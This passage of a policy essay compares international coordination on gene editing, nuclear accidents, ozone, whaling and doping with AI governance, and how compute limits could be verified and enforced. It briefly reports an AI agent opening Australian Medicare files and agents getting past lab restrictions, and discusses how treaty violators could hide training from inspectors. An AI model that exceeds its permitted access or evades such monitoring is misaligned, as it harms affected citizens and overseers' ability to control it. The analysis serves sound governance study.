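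Countries could start a race by believing they are already in one. American companies and officials already cite Chinese competition as a reason to avoid regulation. If Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is seeking permanent dominance, they may decide they have to race, and Americans will then take this as proof that they were right about the competition. Exaggerating a rival's ambitions therefore does some of the same harm as a real increase in hostility.

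Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on safety might succeed even if governments can't agree on limits. The racing model gives a reason to try it that doesn't depend on trust. If researchers found a way to halve the time each precaution takes, a country with the same lead and enmity could take twice as many precautions in the same time.

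## Would countries acting together notice and correct mistakes sooner?

Extra time for precautions helps only if people notice what is going wrong and can correct it. Supporters of coordination expect countries to do both sooner if they act together, because a warning would reach all of them and a single decision could correct all their rules. Opponents expect a common rule to be slow to change. They also fear that if every country follows it, none will be doing anything different enough to show that it was a mistake.

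### The first edited babies

The best-documented failure to pass on a warning is the case of He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) describes how He Jiankui met the first two couples for his trial on 10 June 2017. Six more couples joined later, and in every couple the man had HIV and took drugs to control it. The babies were already unlikely to catch the virus from their fathers, because doctors can wash it off sperm before IVF. He Jiankui hoped to protect the children from HIV for life, and spare them the discrimination their fathers had suffered, by using CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells.

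In October 2018 one of the women gave birth to twin girls. One twin had the edit in only one of her two copies of the gene, so it would not protect her. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) adds that neither girl had the natural mutation that He Jiankui wanted to imitate, and that the procedure had changed DNA elsewhere in their genomes. A third child was born to another couple in 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Officials had found that he forged ethics papers and sent other people to take the couples' blood tests, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment.

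He Jiankui had not kept his plans very secret. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, later counted about sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. His doctoral supervisor, Michael Deem of Rice University in Texas, sat in on the first consent meeting, although Deem's lawyers say he never met anyone whose embryos the team edited. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, tried to talk him out of it and later urged him to get proper ethical approval. When news came in April 2018 that a woman was pregnant, Quake congratulated him. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of his companies, told him that the experiment endangered the child without meeting a real medical need, and asked not to hear more about it.

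Two others at Stanford thought they could still stop him. In January 2018 Matthew Porteus, a children's cancer doctor, spent at least half an hour explaining why the plan was wrong, and assumed he had succeeded. The bioethicist William Hurlbut also tried to slow him down. Neither knew that the trial was under way and that a first attempt to start a pregnancy had already failed. Stanford later cleared Quake, Porteus and Hurlbut, but published no details of its inquiry.

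No warning appears to have reached an authority able to stop the trial. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, reports that some who knew felt uneasy but defended their silence by saying they had been unsure of his intentions. Chen and colleagues suggest other reasons: scientists usually treat each other's messages as confidential, colleagues may shun someone who reports a peer, and foreigners may not have known how China regulated such work. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020), in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*, emphasise the simpler problem that it wasn't clear whom to tell.

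Sixty people could have raised the alarm, but none did. If each had been only 5% likely to do so, independently of the others, there would have been about a 95% chance that at least one would. Their silence suggests that the same few obstacles stopped most of them. If so, removing one obstacle could make a large difference.

The rules were also vague. In February 2017 a committee of the American national academies wrote that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. He Jiankui told one of its members, the bioethicist Alta Charo, that he had met all the criteria. Charo doubts that a moratorium would have stopped him, and she may be right. But a clear rule might have helped the witnesses, because they would have had to judge only whether he was breaking it, not whether his reasons were good enough.

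### Somewhere to report

Chen and colleagues think the scientists who knew had a duty to speak. They base this on professional codes, which require researchers to report misconduct even when doing so involves some personal sacrifice. They don't rely on the familiar principle that people should prevent great harm when they can do so with little sacrifice, because these scientists might have had to sacrifice a good deal by speaking. But a duty to report is hard to carry out if nobody is there to receive the report.

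Schaefer and colleagues therefore proposed an international mechanism for reporting unethical germline experiments. Victor Dzau, the president of the US National Academy of Medicine, and two colleagues asked for such a mechanism in an editorial within weeks of the announcement of the twins' birth, according to HPPR's *Scientists say gene edited babies claim is wake up call for world* (2018). *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), by a commission of the American academies and Britain's Royal Society, recommended a mechanism that would receive concerns, pass them to the relevant national authorities and disclose them publicly. The World Health Organization's panel also wanted a confidential way to report illegal or unethical research, according to the National Academies' *WHO Panel Recommends Global Standards for Oversight and Governance* (2021).

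In the He case, such a body would have had to contact Chinese regulators, since only they could shut down the trial. The regulators could have done so without a new treaty or another country's consent. China's 2003 ethical guidelines already ruled out implanting an edited embryo, although Chen and colleagues note that the guidelines were not legally binding. The body would have connected foreigners who had the information with officials who could act on it, without limiting China's right to make its own rules.

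A body that took confidential complaints would not have removed every obstacle. Some of the people who knew were in China, including, according to Cohen, at least one politician, and they already had somewhere to report what they knew. Confidential complaints can also be mistaken or malicious, so the body would need staff who could check them before accusing anyone.

The experiment came to light in November 2018, when Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found a description that the scientist had posted on China's official register of clinical trials. The scientist had registered the trial on 8 November, when the twins had already been born and the mother of the third child was pregnant. Axios' *Pressure mounts to keep tabs on powerful biotechnologies* (2021) reports that the WHO panel wanted earlier laboratory work on embryos to be registered too. Such a register might have drawn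 attention to his plans sooner, but only if he had registered that work promptly.

### When the witness is a company

An AI incident usually leaves a better record than a private conversation does, but the company responsible often holds it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A developer can normally examine what its agent did and why, but a foreign government can see only what happened on its own systems, where an AI agent may look much like an ordinary hacker. How soon the government can protect its citizens therefore depends partly on how soon the company discovers the incident and reports it.

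A confidential channel might have been enough for some of He's colleagues, who gained nothing from the experiment. But a company may lose customers or face a lawsuit if it reports an incident, so it needs an obligation to report and a deadline. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But an agent that opened health records without injuring anyone would probably fall outside the law's definition, and the law does not require Californian officials to warn Australia.

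Countries could close this gap with a narrow agreement. It might require a company that discovers its AI has entered a government's systems to tell that government within, say, three days. Governments could adopt this rule even if they disagreed completely about how powerful AI should become.

### The channels that exist in 2026

Two scientific bodies watch for slower-moving dangers. One produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work, and experts nominated by about thirty countries advise him. The report summarises the evidence without recommending policies. Full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between because a yearly report was too slow for the subject.

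The other body is the United Nations' scientific panel. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists the General Assembly resolution that set up both the panel and an accompanying Global Dialogue. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, write an annual summary of the evidence, and cover only non-military AI. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

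AI incidents are hard to count. The World Internet Conference puts the number of documented incidents at about 400 in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from a monitor that searches news reports, so part of the increase presumably reflects journalists' growing interest in AI. The monitor also misses incidents that companies don't disclose.

A yearly report is too slow to warn governments of a sudden problem. In September 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Washington, the United States and China agreed to an arrangement that could give faster warning (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

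Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, they promised closer cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, but announced no major breakthrough.

The most specific addition concerned weapons. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two sides had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions alone (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese state news agency said more generally that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen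 meeting extended that principle to other major uses of force.

The meeting did not bring the countries closer to deciding together how far AI development should go. In a speech at the same summit, Trump opposed any global regulation that could restrain superintelligence and said the United States would not allow it (Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*).

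Neither government appears to have published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, or the name of the office that would receive reports. An AI agent that enters a foreign hospital's computers might count, but it is unclear whether one that gets past its restrictions inside a laboratory and harms nobody would. It is also unclear whether companies must first report incidents to their own governments. If not, officials may have nothing to pass on.

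The channel may also depend on relations that have little to do with AI safety, and it would be of little use in an emergency if either side closed it to protest about something else. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American limits on AI chips, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the limits and an unfinished tariff deal to test the détente.

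### Do shared warnings require shared decisions?

The history of nuclear power suggests that countries acting together would not notice and correct mistakes sooner. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell neighbouring countries. It announced the accident only after workers arriving at a Swedish power station set off radiation alarms two days later. By September countries had negotiated a convention that requires a government to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The convention leaves each country to decide whether to have nuclear power, and some members closed their reactors while others built more.

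But a government may hesitate to warn others if it expects to suffer for it. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A Chinese official deciding whether to report a dangerous AI failure might worry that Americans would use the report to justify tighter chip controls. An American official might worry that a report would reveal a useful technique. Countries that want warnings may therefore have to agree on what to report and on what they will not do with the warnings.

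A warning also doesn't guarantee a correction. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone, in the hope of preventing miscarriage. In 1971 American researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, and the US government told doctors to stop using it in pregnancy. The findings were public, but France didn't act until 1977. A common authority could have stopped this use everywhere in 1971, but it could also have taken until 1977 to decide, and the American warning might then have been delayed too.

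A country that acts on a warning about a drug like DES can protect its own people even if other countries ignore it. With an AI system that could endanger everyone, sharing a warning is not enough, because a country that acts on it can't protect its own people if others don't.

### Four rules that people tried to change

A shared rule can spread a correction quickly or delay it for everyone. Scientists paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 and soon replaced the pause with guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 1976. Researchers with federal grants had to work in laboratories with set levels of containment and could not do some experiments. Over the next few years, scientists found that the weakened bacteria they used were very unlikely to survive outside the laboratory or make anyone ill. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, and by the early 1980s most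 experiments needed little special approval.

This was easy partly because the NIH could revise its guidelines without a vote in Congress, which had considered several bills on the subject but passed none. The evidence also came within a few years. The scientists bound by the rules wanted them loosened, which made change easier. But they also helped judge whether their own work was safe, which is a reason for some suspicion.

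The Montreal Protocol has a procedure for tightening its limits. Scientific panels report to the members at least every four years. If members then want to phase out a listed chemical sooner, they try to reach consensus. If they can't, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing members and the others. The decision binds every member, including those that opposed it, and takes effect about six months after formal notice, without parliaments having to ratify it.

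Members used this procedure almost at once. The 1987 treaty required only a 50% cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 members agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996 for richer countries. But the procedure works only for chemicals already on the list. To control hydrofluorocarbons, countries needed a formal amendment, which they agreed on in 2016 and the United States ratified only in 2022.

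Whaling is the clearest example of a pause that became hard to end. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catches at zero from the 1985–86 season, with a plan to review the evidence by 1990 and consider new limits. Its scientists worked out a cautious method for setting catches, but in 1993 the chairman of the scientific committee resigned because the Commission had not adopted it. The Commission accepted the method the following year but has never used it to allow commercial whaling. Norway, which had formally objected to the halt, resumed hunting in 1993, and Japan left the Commission in 2019.

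Japan's 2018 proposal to resume limited commercial whaling lost by 41 votes to 27. Changing the limit takes three-quarters of the votes, but the proposal would have failed under a simple majority too, so the voting rule alone doesn't explain the deadlock. Many members had come to oppose killing whales at all, so evidence that some species had recovered gave them no reason to resume whaling. Whether the Commission failed to correct a mistake therefore depends on whether the halt was meant to save whale populations or individual whales.

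A British committee recommended the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1984, Parliament made it law in 1990, and other countries adopted it in laws or guidelines without a treaty. At about 14 days the embryo forms the primitive streak, the first sign of its body's layout, and can no longer split into twins. For decades nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in a laboratory, so the limit did not restrict research in practice. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule.

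In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines to stop forbidding experiments that grow human embryos past 14 days, and recommended that reviewers consider them case by case. The society could not change national laws. The British regulator has since favoured a limit of 28 days, which would require an Act of Parliament. Scientists can explain what they might learn between day 14 and day 28, but legislators cannot determine by experiment how much respect they owe an embryo. The 14-day limit is also useful as a compromise, and people who accepted it may fear that a new limit would be temporary too.

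In these cases, agreement about the goal mattered at least as much as the voting rule. Members of the Montreal Protocol still wanted to save the ozone layer, so they could use new measurements to settle arguments about phase-out dates. A common rule about the health of edited embryos might be revised in the same way, but one about which traits parents may choose would probably be hard to revise, like the whaling halt, because countries would disagree about the goal.

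Quick corrections also don't always require an international decision. Zou and colleagues recount that leading Chinese ethicists called in *Nature* in May 2019 for better regulation, registration and monitoring. By the end of 2020, about two years after the twins were announced, China had passed the bans described earlier without negotiating with any other country.

### When a halt outlives its reasons

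A moratorium on heritable editing might never end, as Kerry Lynn Macintosh fears, even if everyone meant well. A government that ends it too early may have to answer to the parents of an injured child, while few people will blame a government for treatments that were never developed. The moratorium also prevents scientists from collecting some of the evidence that could justify ending it. Laboratory work can show that an edit is accurate, but scientists would have to follow people who carry the edit to learn whether they stay healthy into old age.

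American budget riders offer her some support. In 1996 Congress attached to a spending bill a ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and it has renewed the ban every year since. International agreements can become permanent too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which members had to decide whether to extend it for a further period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, though many would say the reasons for it still applied.

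Other halts have ended. In October 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu and coronaviruses more dangerous. Officials had set out to write a policy for reviewing such experiments, and they lifted the pause in December 2017 once they had one. Kaan and colleagues argue that any moratorium needs either a fixed term, usually with the option to extend it, or a named event that ends it. They don't think a halt with neither is really a moratorium.

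A halt on advanced AI would need more careful exit conditions, since ending it too soon might be fatal. Finke judges possible conditions by whether they track the real danger, how much freedom they leave each country, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties. Finke gives the most weight to tracking the danger and the least to precedent.

A fixed end date for a halt on AI development is easy to check, but the halt would end whether or not AI had become safer. Companies that expected it to lapse could spend its last year preparing for a burst of development. A council of experts could base the decision to end the halt more closely on the danger, and Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until there is an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. But governments might weigh unemployment against extinction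 differently from the experts and refuse to let them decide. The council could instead check whether researchers had solved a published list of technical problems, as mathematicians check claimed solutions to famous problems. Someone would have to choose the right problems in advance, and companies would try to satisfy the list even if the danger remained.

Finke recommends combining these ideas. Countries would agree to a fixed period and create an organisation at the start to work out the conditions for resuming development. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a leading data centre. If the notice period were much longer, a country outside the agreement might catch up before members could respond.

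This plan postpones the hardest question but makes someone responsible for answering it. The default also matters if the organisation or the governments can't agree. Suppose any decision needs three-quarters of the votes, and 60% of members want to end a halt while 40% want to keep it. If the halt continues until members vote to end it, it stays in place. If it lapses unless members vote to renew it, it ends, and it would end even if the 60% wanted to keep it.

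Macintosh's argument is a good reason to let a halt on heritable editing lapse automatically. If it lapsed, most countries would still have their own laws, and the first mistakes would affect few people. If a halt on superintelligence were set to lapse automatically, just over a quarter of the members could remove everyone's protection. A cautious government would probably prefer a halt that continued by default, even if it might last too long.

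### Learning from countries that differ

People who favour national paths argue that differences between countries help people notice mistakes. A West German company began selling thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it for morning sickness. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the FDA kept asking for better evidence and never approved it. By the time doctors in West Germany and Australia identified the danger in late 1961, the drug had injured about 10,000 babies, very few of them American.

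If a world regulator had approved thalidomide, the drug would have harmed many more American babies, and doctors would have had no large population with few injuries to compare against. A more cautious world regulator could have saved the German babies as well, but nobody could have counted on that in 1957. Caplan fears a world state with no free neighbours partly for the same reason.

*Heritable Human Genome Editing* leaves each country to decide whether to permit editing, but calls for an international scientific panel and for comparing results across borders, because the first uses would involve so few people. Suppose an edit makes one child in 50 seriously ill, and five countries each have 20 edited children. Doctors might need to see at least two cases before becoming suspicious, and a single country has about a 6% chance of seeing that many. If the five countries combine their records,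 the chance is about 60%, but the comparison works only if they measure the same things. Countries that had allowed no editing would be useful too, because their records would show how common the illness is in other children.

The policy-experiment models described earlier give a reason to doubt that countries would choose policies from which others could learn much. Countries would also learn from some policy differences too late. When doctors found cancers in the daughters of women who had taken DES, most of those daughters were in their teens or early twenties. If a heritable edit caused dementia at sixty, countries that permitted it might edit two generations before anyone noticed. The countries that refused would be safe, but they could not undo the harm elsewhere, and some edited people would probably have moved to them and had children.

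When a harm is global, governments have no unaffected country to compare with. They would have to learn from near misses instead, such as an AI agent that gets past its restrictions but does nothing further, or one that enters a foreign computer system and does little damage. Governments can compare these incidents while there is still time to change course, but only if the companies involved disclose events they would rather hide.

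## Can a worldwide rule be checked and enforced?

A company that would hide an accident would probably also hide a broken rule, and a government might too. Countries that give up something valuable therefore want to check that others are doing the same, and to be able to respond to cheating. Both depend on what inspectors could find. Frontier AI training is probably easier to detect than embryo editing, because it takes a building full of scarce chips, while an edited embryo is about a tenth of a millimetre across and could come from an ordinary fertility clinic.

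### Counting the chips

Most plans for checking an AI agreement start with chips, because anyone can copy software but very few companies can make the chips that train the best models. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. Inspectors at these factories could record every new chip and track it to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for at least the next few years, because nobody could build a rival factory in secret. But they consider only whether tracking is technically possible, and the governments and companies involved might refuse to allow it.

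Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. The research organisation Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch's figures, think further work could probably trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten hidden sites with 100,000 chips each. However, if inspectors were tracking all new chips, a country that hid some at the start of an agreement would have trouble replacing them as they wore out.

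Inspectors would also have to examine the chips, not just the paperwork. Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) describes an American indictment in which smugglers allegedly used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummy machines, and sent the real servers to China. Anyone who checked only the labels would have thought the servers had never left.

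### Inside a declared data centre

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know how they are used. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that companies declare how they use large groups of chips. Inspectors would check that the declarations are true and that the declared work follows the rules. They would also look for undeclared work at both known and hidden data centres.

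Suppose a company declares that it used its chips throughout March to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could choose short periods at random, repeat the declared calculations on computers they trust, and compare the results. Power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. If 1% of the periods contained forbidden training and inspectors could always recognise it, checking 100 periods would give them a 63% chance of finding at least one violation, and checking 300 would give them 95%.

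Other devices could copy the data passing between chips, or the chips could keep their own secure records. Researchers are still developing these methods. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including while it ran training hidden within work declared as serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Neither method would reveal an undeclared data centre.

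Ordinary inspections could start sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates them as usable now, but they need a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site continuously. American slaughterhouses are a precedent, since they may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

Companies and governments will worry that inspectors might take secrets, such as a leading model's weights, which are the result of years of expensive work. To prevent this, inspectors could run their tests inside a sealed group of computers that releases only a "pass" or "fail". But both sides would have to trust those computers, and China and the United States might each suspect that the other's chips have a hidden back door. Baker and colleagues think that monitoring devices outside the chips would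 be easier to trust, because both sides could examine them. Precise checks might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect cheats could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, inspectors would rely more on methods such as interviewing staff, protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, and using information from national intelligence agencies. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, so a forbidden project might be difficult to keep secret. Keeping it secret would be easier if AI systems took over most of the research.

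Together, these methods are only as effective as the weakest one a cheating government can choose to face. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centres but only 20% at hidden ones, a determined government would build a hidden one.

### Hidden sites and cheaper training

A data centre with about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws roughly 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that satellites can see. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. With 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computer program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in a set of satellite images but missed all four below that size. They warn that the 10,000-chip figure comes from this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a government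 trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

Whether a hidden site could break an agreement depends on the agreement's limit on computation for one training run. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach different limits if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated maximum.

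| Ceiling (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A ceiling of 10²⁷ would be much easier to enforce, because anyone breaking it would need a site large enough to find. A ceiling of 10²⁴ might be safer, but a country could break it at a site whose cooling equipment looks like a hotel's air conditioning. This is a good reason to track chips from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips over searching for rogue data centres. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor groups as small as 16 H100 chips.

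More efficient training would make a worldwide rule harder to check and enforce. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given capability each year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,250 in three years. People might also spread training over many small sites or use chips from gaming computers, which most of these plans do not track. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that inspectors could prevent violations indefinitely. They see verification more as a way to give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

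### Enforcement by one country

In November 2026 the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. Earlier controls had restricted sales to China, but smugglers brought chips in through other countries, and Chinese companies rented computing power in places such as Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Commerce Department filed the new rule on 16 November and put it into effect three days later.

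The United States now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Exporters also need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere that will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence, and that data centres must check who owns or controls their customers. The United States may cut off foreign companies that break the rule and restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

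The limit equals the maximum power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Satellites could not reliably find so few chips, so the rule depends heavily on data centres knowing their customers. The limit would also be loose for a treaty as strict as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, because 750 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in under six weeks.

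These controls show that a country with power over the supply of chips can enforce rules far beyond its borders. But the United States is enforcing its own policy, which it can also loosen. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review. In November, according to CNA, Trump suggested that he might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, once newer models had overtaken them.

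CNA also reports that China's commerce ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" with the new rule and threatened countermeasures. When the United States extended other export restrictions in September 2025, China responded with sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets and electronics. Both governments then shelved their measures. An international body could enforce limits at the same points in the chip supply chain, but China would have little reason to accept limits that left American companies free to buy as many chips as they liked.

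A treaty would also need a response to cheating. When the evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation, then inspecting more closely, and then demanding a temporary shutdown or imposing partial penalties. If a country seriously violates the agreement, the others could stop complying too, impose sanctions or export controls, withdraw security guarantees, or even attack. Baker and colleagues hope the threat would be enough, since carrying it out would hurt both sides. Such threats might work on most countries. Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's data centres, and expects damage to their reputation to be the main deterrent for the great powers. That may be too weak if a leader believes cheating would bring permanent dominance.

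### What an edited embryo leaves behind

Some human enhancements are easier to detect than others. A scan can show a brain implant, and a blood or urine test can detect many drugs for days or weeks after use. Embryo selection leaves no trace in the embryo, because it does not alter genes.

Editing can leave a trace, but an inspector would need the right samples to find it. Suppose a clinic changes one DNA letter to a version that lowers cholesterol and that many people already carry. A test of the child alone would show nothing unusual. Testing both parents as well could show that the letter came from neither of them. Natural mutation could also explain this, but the chance of it making that particular change is only about one in 100 million, so the result would be strong evidence of editing.

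But to find such cases, a government would have to test the DNA of entire families, and it would usually learn of an edit only after the child was born. It makes more sense to control the people who could start the pregnancy. Scott says British clinics need a licence for treatment with embryos, and the law offers no licence for placing an edited embryo in a woman. A clinic that did it anyway could lose the right to provide the fertility treatments it relies on for income.

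Funders can refuse to support unauthorised pregnancies, and journals can refuse to publish research on them. These are serious threats to scientists who want a career and recognition, and prison, where He Jiankui was sent, is a stronger one. But a private clinic with rich customers may want neither grants nor publications. Enforcement also depends on a government that wants the rule to succeed, and Haiden expects competing governments to have reasons to allow enhancement secretly.

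### Companies and patients who can move

Origin Genomics, a company in New York, is still at the laboratory stage. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, it stores embryos donated by families with serious inherited diseases, takes stem cells from the embryos, and tests gene editors on those cells. It also tests editors on other cells, including some with a mutation that causes breast cancer. NPR does not report that the company has started a pregnancy.

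Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes to gather enough evidence to persuade Congress to lift the funding rider and convince regulators elsewhere. She says the company wants only to prevent disease and will proceed slowly, with independent oversight. One couple has donated three embryos and invested in the company. The woman carries a mutation that makes bowel cancer very likely, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13.

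Critics doubt that companies will limit themselves to disease. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the companies' real business is improving babies. Origin's laboratory work does not confirm this prediction. Tools for correcting a disease gene could help with enhancement later, but most traits that parents might want to enhance involve many genes, and editing many genes safely would be much harder.

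Preventive, in San Francisco, is doing similar research. In 2025 it announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be safe, and said it would not use it in people if the research showed that it could not. In November 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had also considered working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. A company could avoid a rule on editing by working elsewhere, although looking for a place to do so does not break any rule.

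The bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". A company could do its research in New York, treat patients in a permissive country and send them home pregnant. This would not require any country to run a secret programme. The best place to stop it would be the clinic abroad, which is outside the home country's control. The home government could still prosecute the company's managers or forbid the export of edited embryos, but it would struggle to get evidence from abroad, just as it would with patients who travel.

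### A worldwide ban on enhancement in sport

Sport already has a worldwide ban on certain enhancements. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes a list of forbidden drugs and methods, and nearly every major sports organisation follows its code. Many elite athletes must tell testers where they will be for one hour each day so that testers can arrive without warning, but few governments would monitor parents this closely to stop them from enhancing their children.

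WADA commissioned a study of how well the doping ban was working. The study, *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) by Rolf Ulrich and colleagues, surveyed 2,167 athletes and estimated that 43.6% of those at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and 57.1% of those at the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar had doped in the past year. According to the University of Tübingen, only 0.5% of biological tests at the World Championships and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games were positive.

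The survey let athletes answer honestly without exposing themselves. Each athlete thought of a person whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past year. Nobody else knew which question an athlete had answered, so a "yes" did not reveal whether that athlete had doped.

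The researchers could still estimate the overall doping rate. Out of 900 athletes, about 300 would get the harmless question, and about 150 of them would say yes. If 412 of the 900 said yes, the other 262 would have come from the roughly 600 who got the doping question, for an estimated rate of about 44%.

The estimates depend on athletes following the instructions. If a fifth of them answered at random, a true rate of 20% would look like 26%, because random answers pull the estimate towards 50%. Random answers alone could not produce the 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games, but other misunderstandings might. After allowing for several possible errors, Ulrich and colleagues still estimated rates of at least 30% and 45%.

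Andrea Petróczi and colleagues disagree. In *Hidden figures*, they used a second survey from the same two events, in which athletes reported only how many statements in a list were true, with one statement about doping and the rest harmless. They estimated much lower doping rates, about 21% for the World Championships and 11% for the Pan-Arab Games. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* replies that the second survey's data are equally compatible with the higher rates.

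Even the lower estimates are far above the share of positive tests. The surveys covered a whole year, while a test can find only what is still detectable that day, so the gap does not directly measure how many cheats the testers missed. Ulrich and colleagues report that 1 to 2% of samples worldwide test positive, but records that track an athlete's blood over time suggest a doping rate of about 14%. Better methods find more cheating, but nobody knows how much remains undetected.

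Governments have sometimes helped athletes cheat. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials passed athletes' urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall and replaced them with clean ones. The former director of the Moscow laboratory revealed the scheme two years later. A worldwide rule therefore needs some inspectors who do not answer to the government they are checking.

Outside elite sport, people would be even harder to police. *A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* cites an anonymous survey of about 3,000 recreational triathletes, which found that 15.1% had used illicit or prescription substances in the previous year to improve memory, attention or similar abilities. Testing whole populations for such drugs would be expensive and intrusive, and some users would have valid prescriptions.

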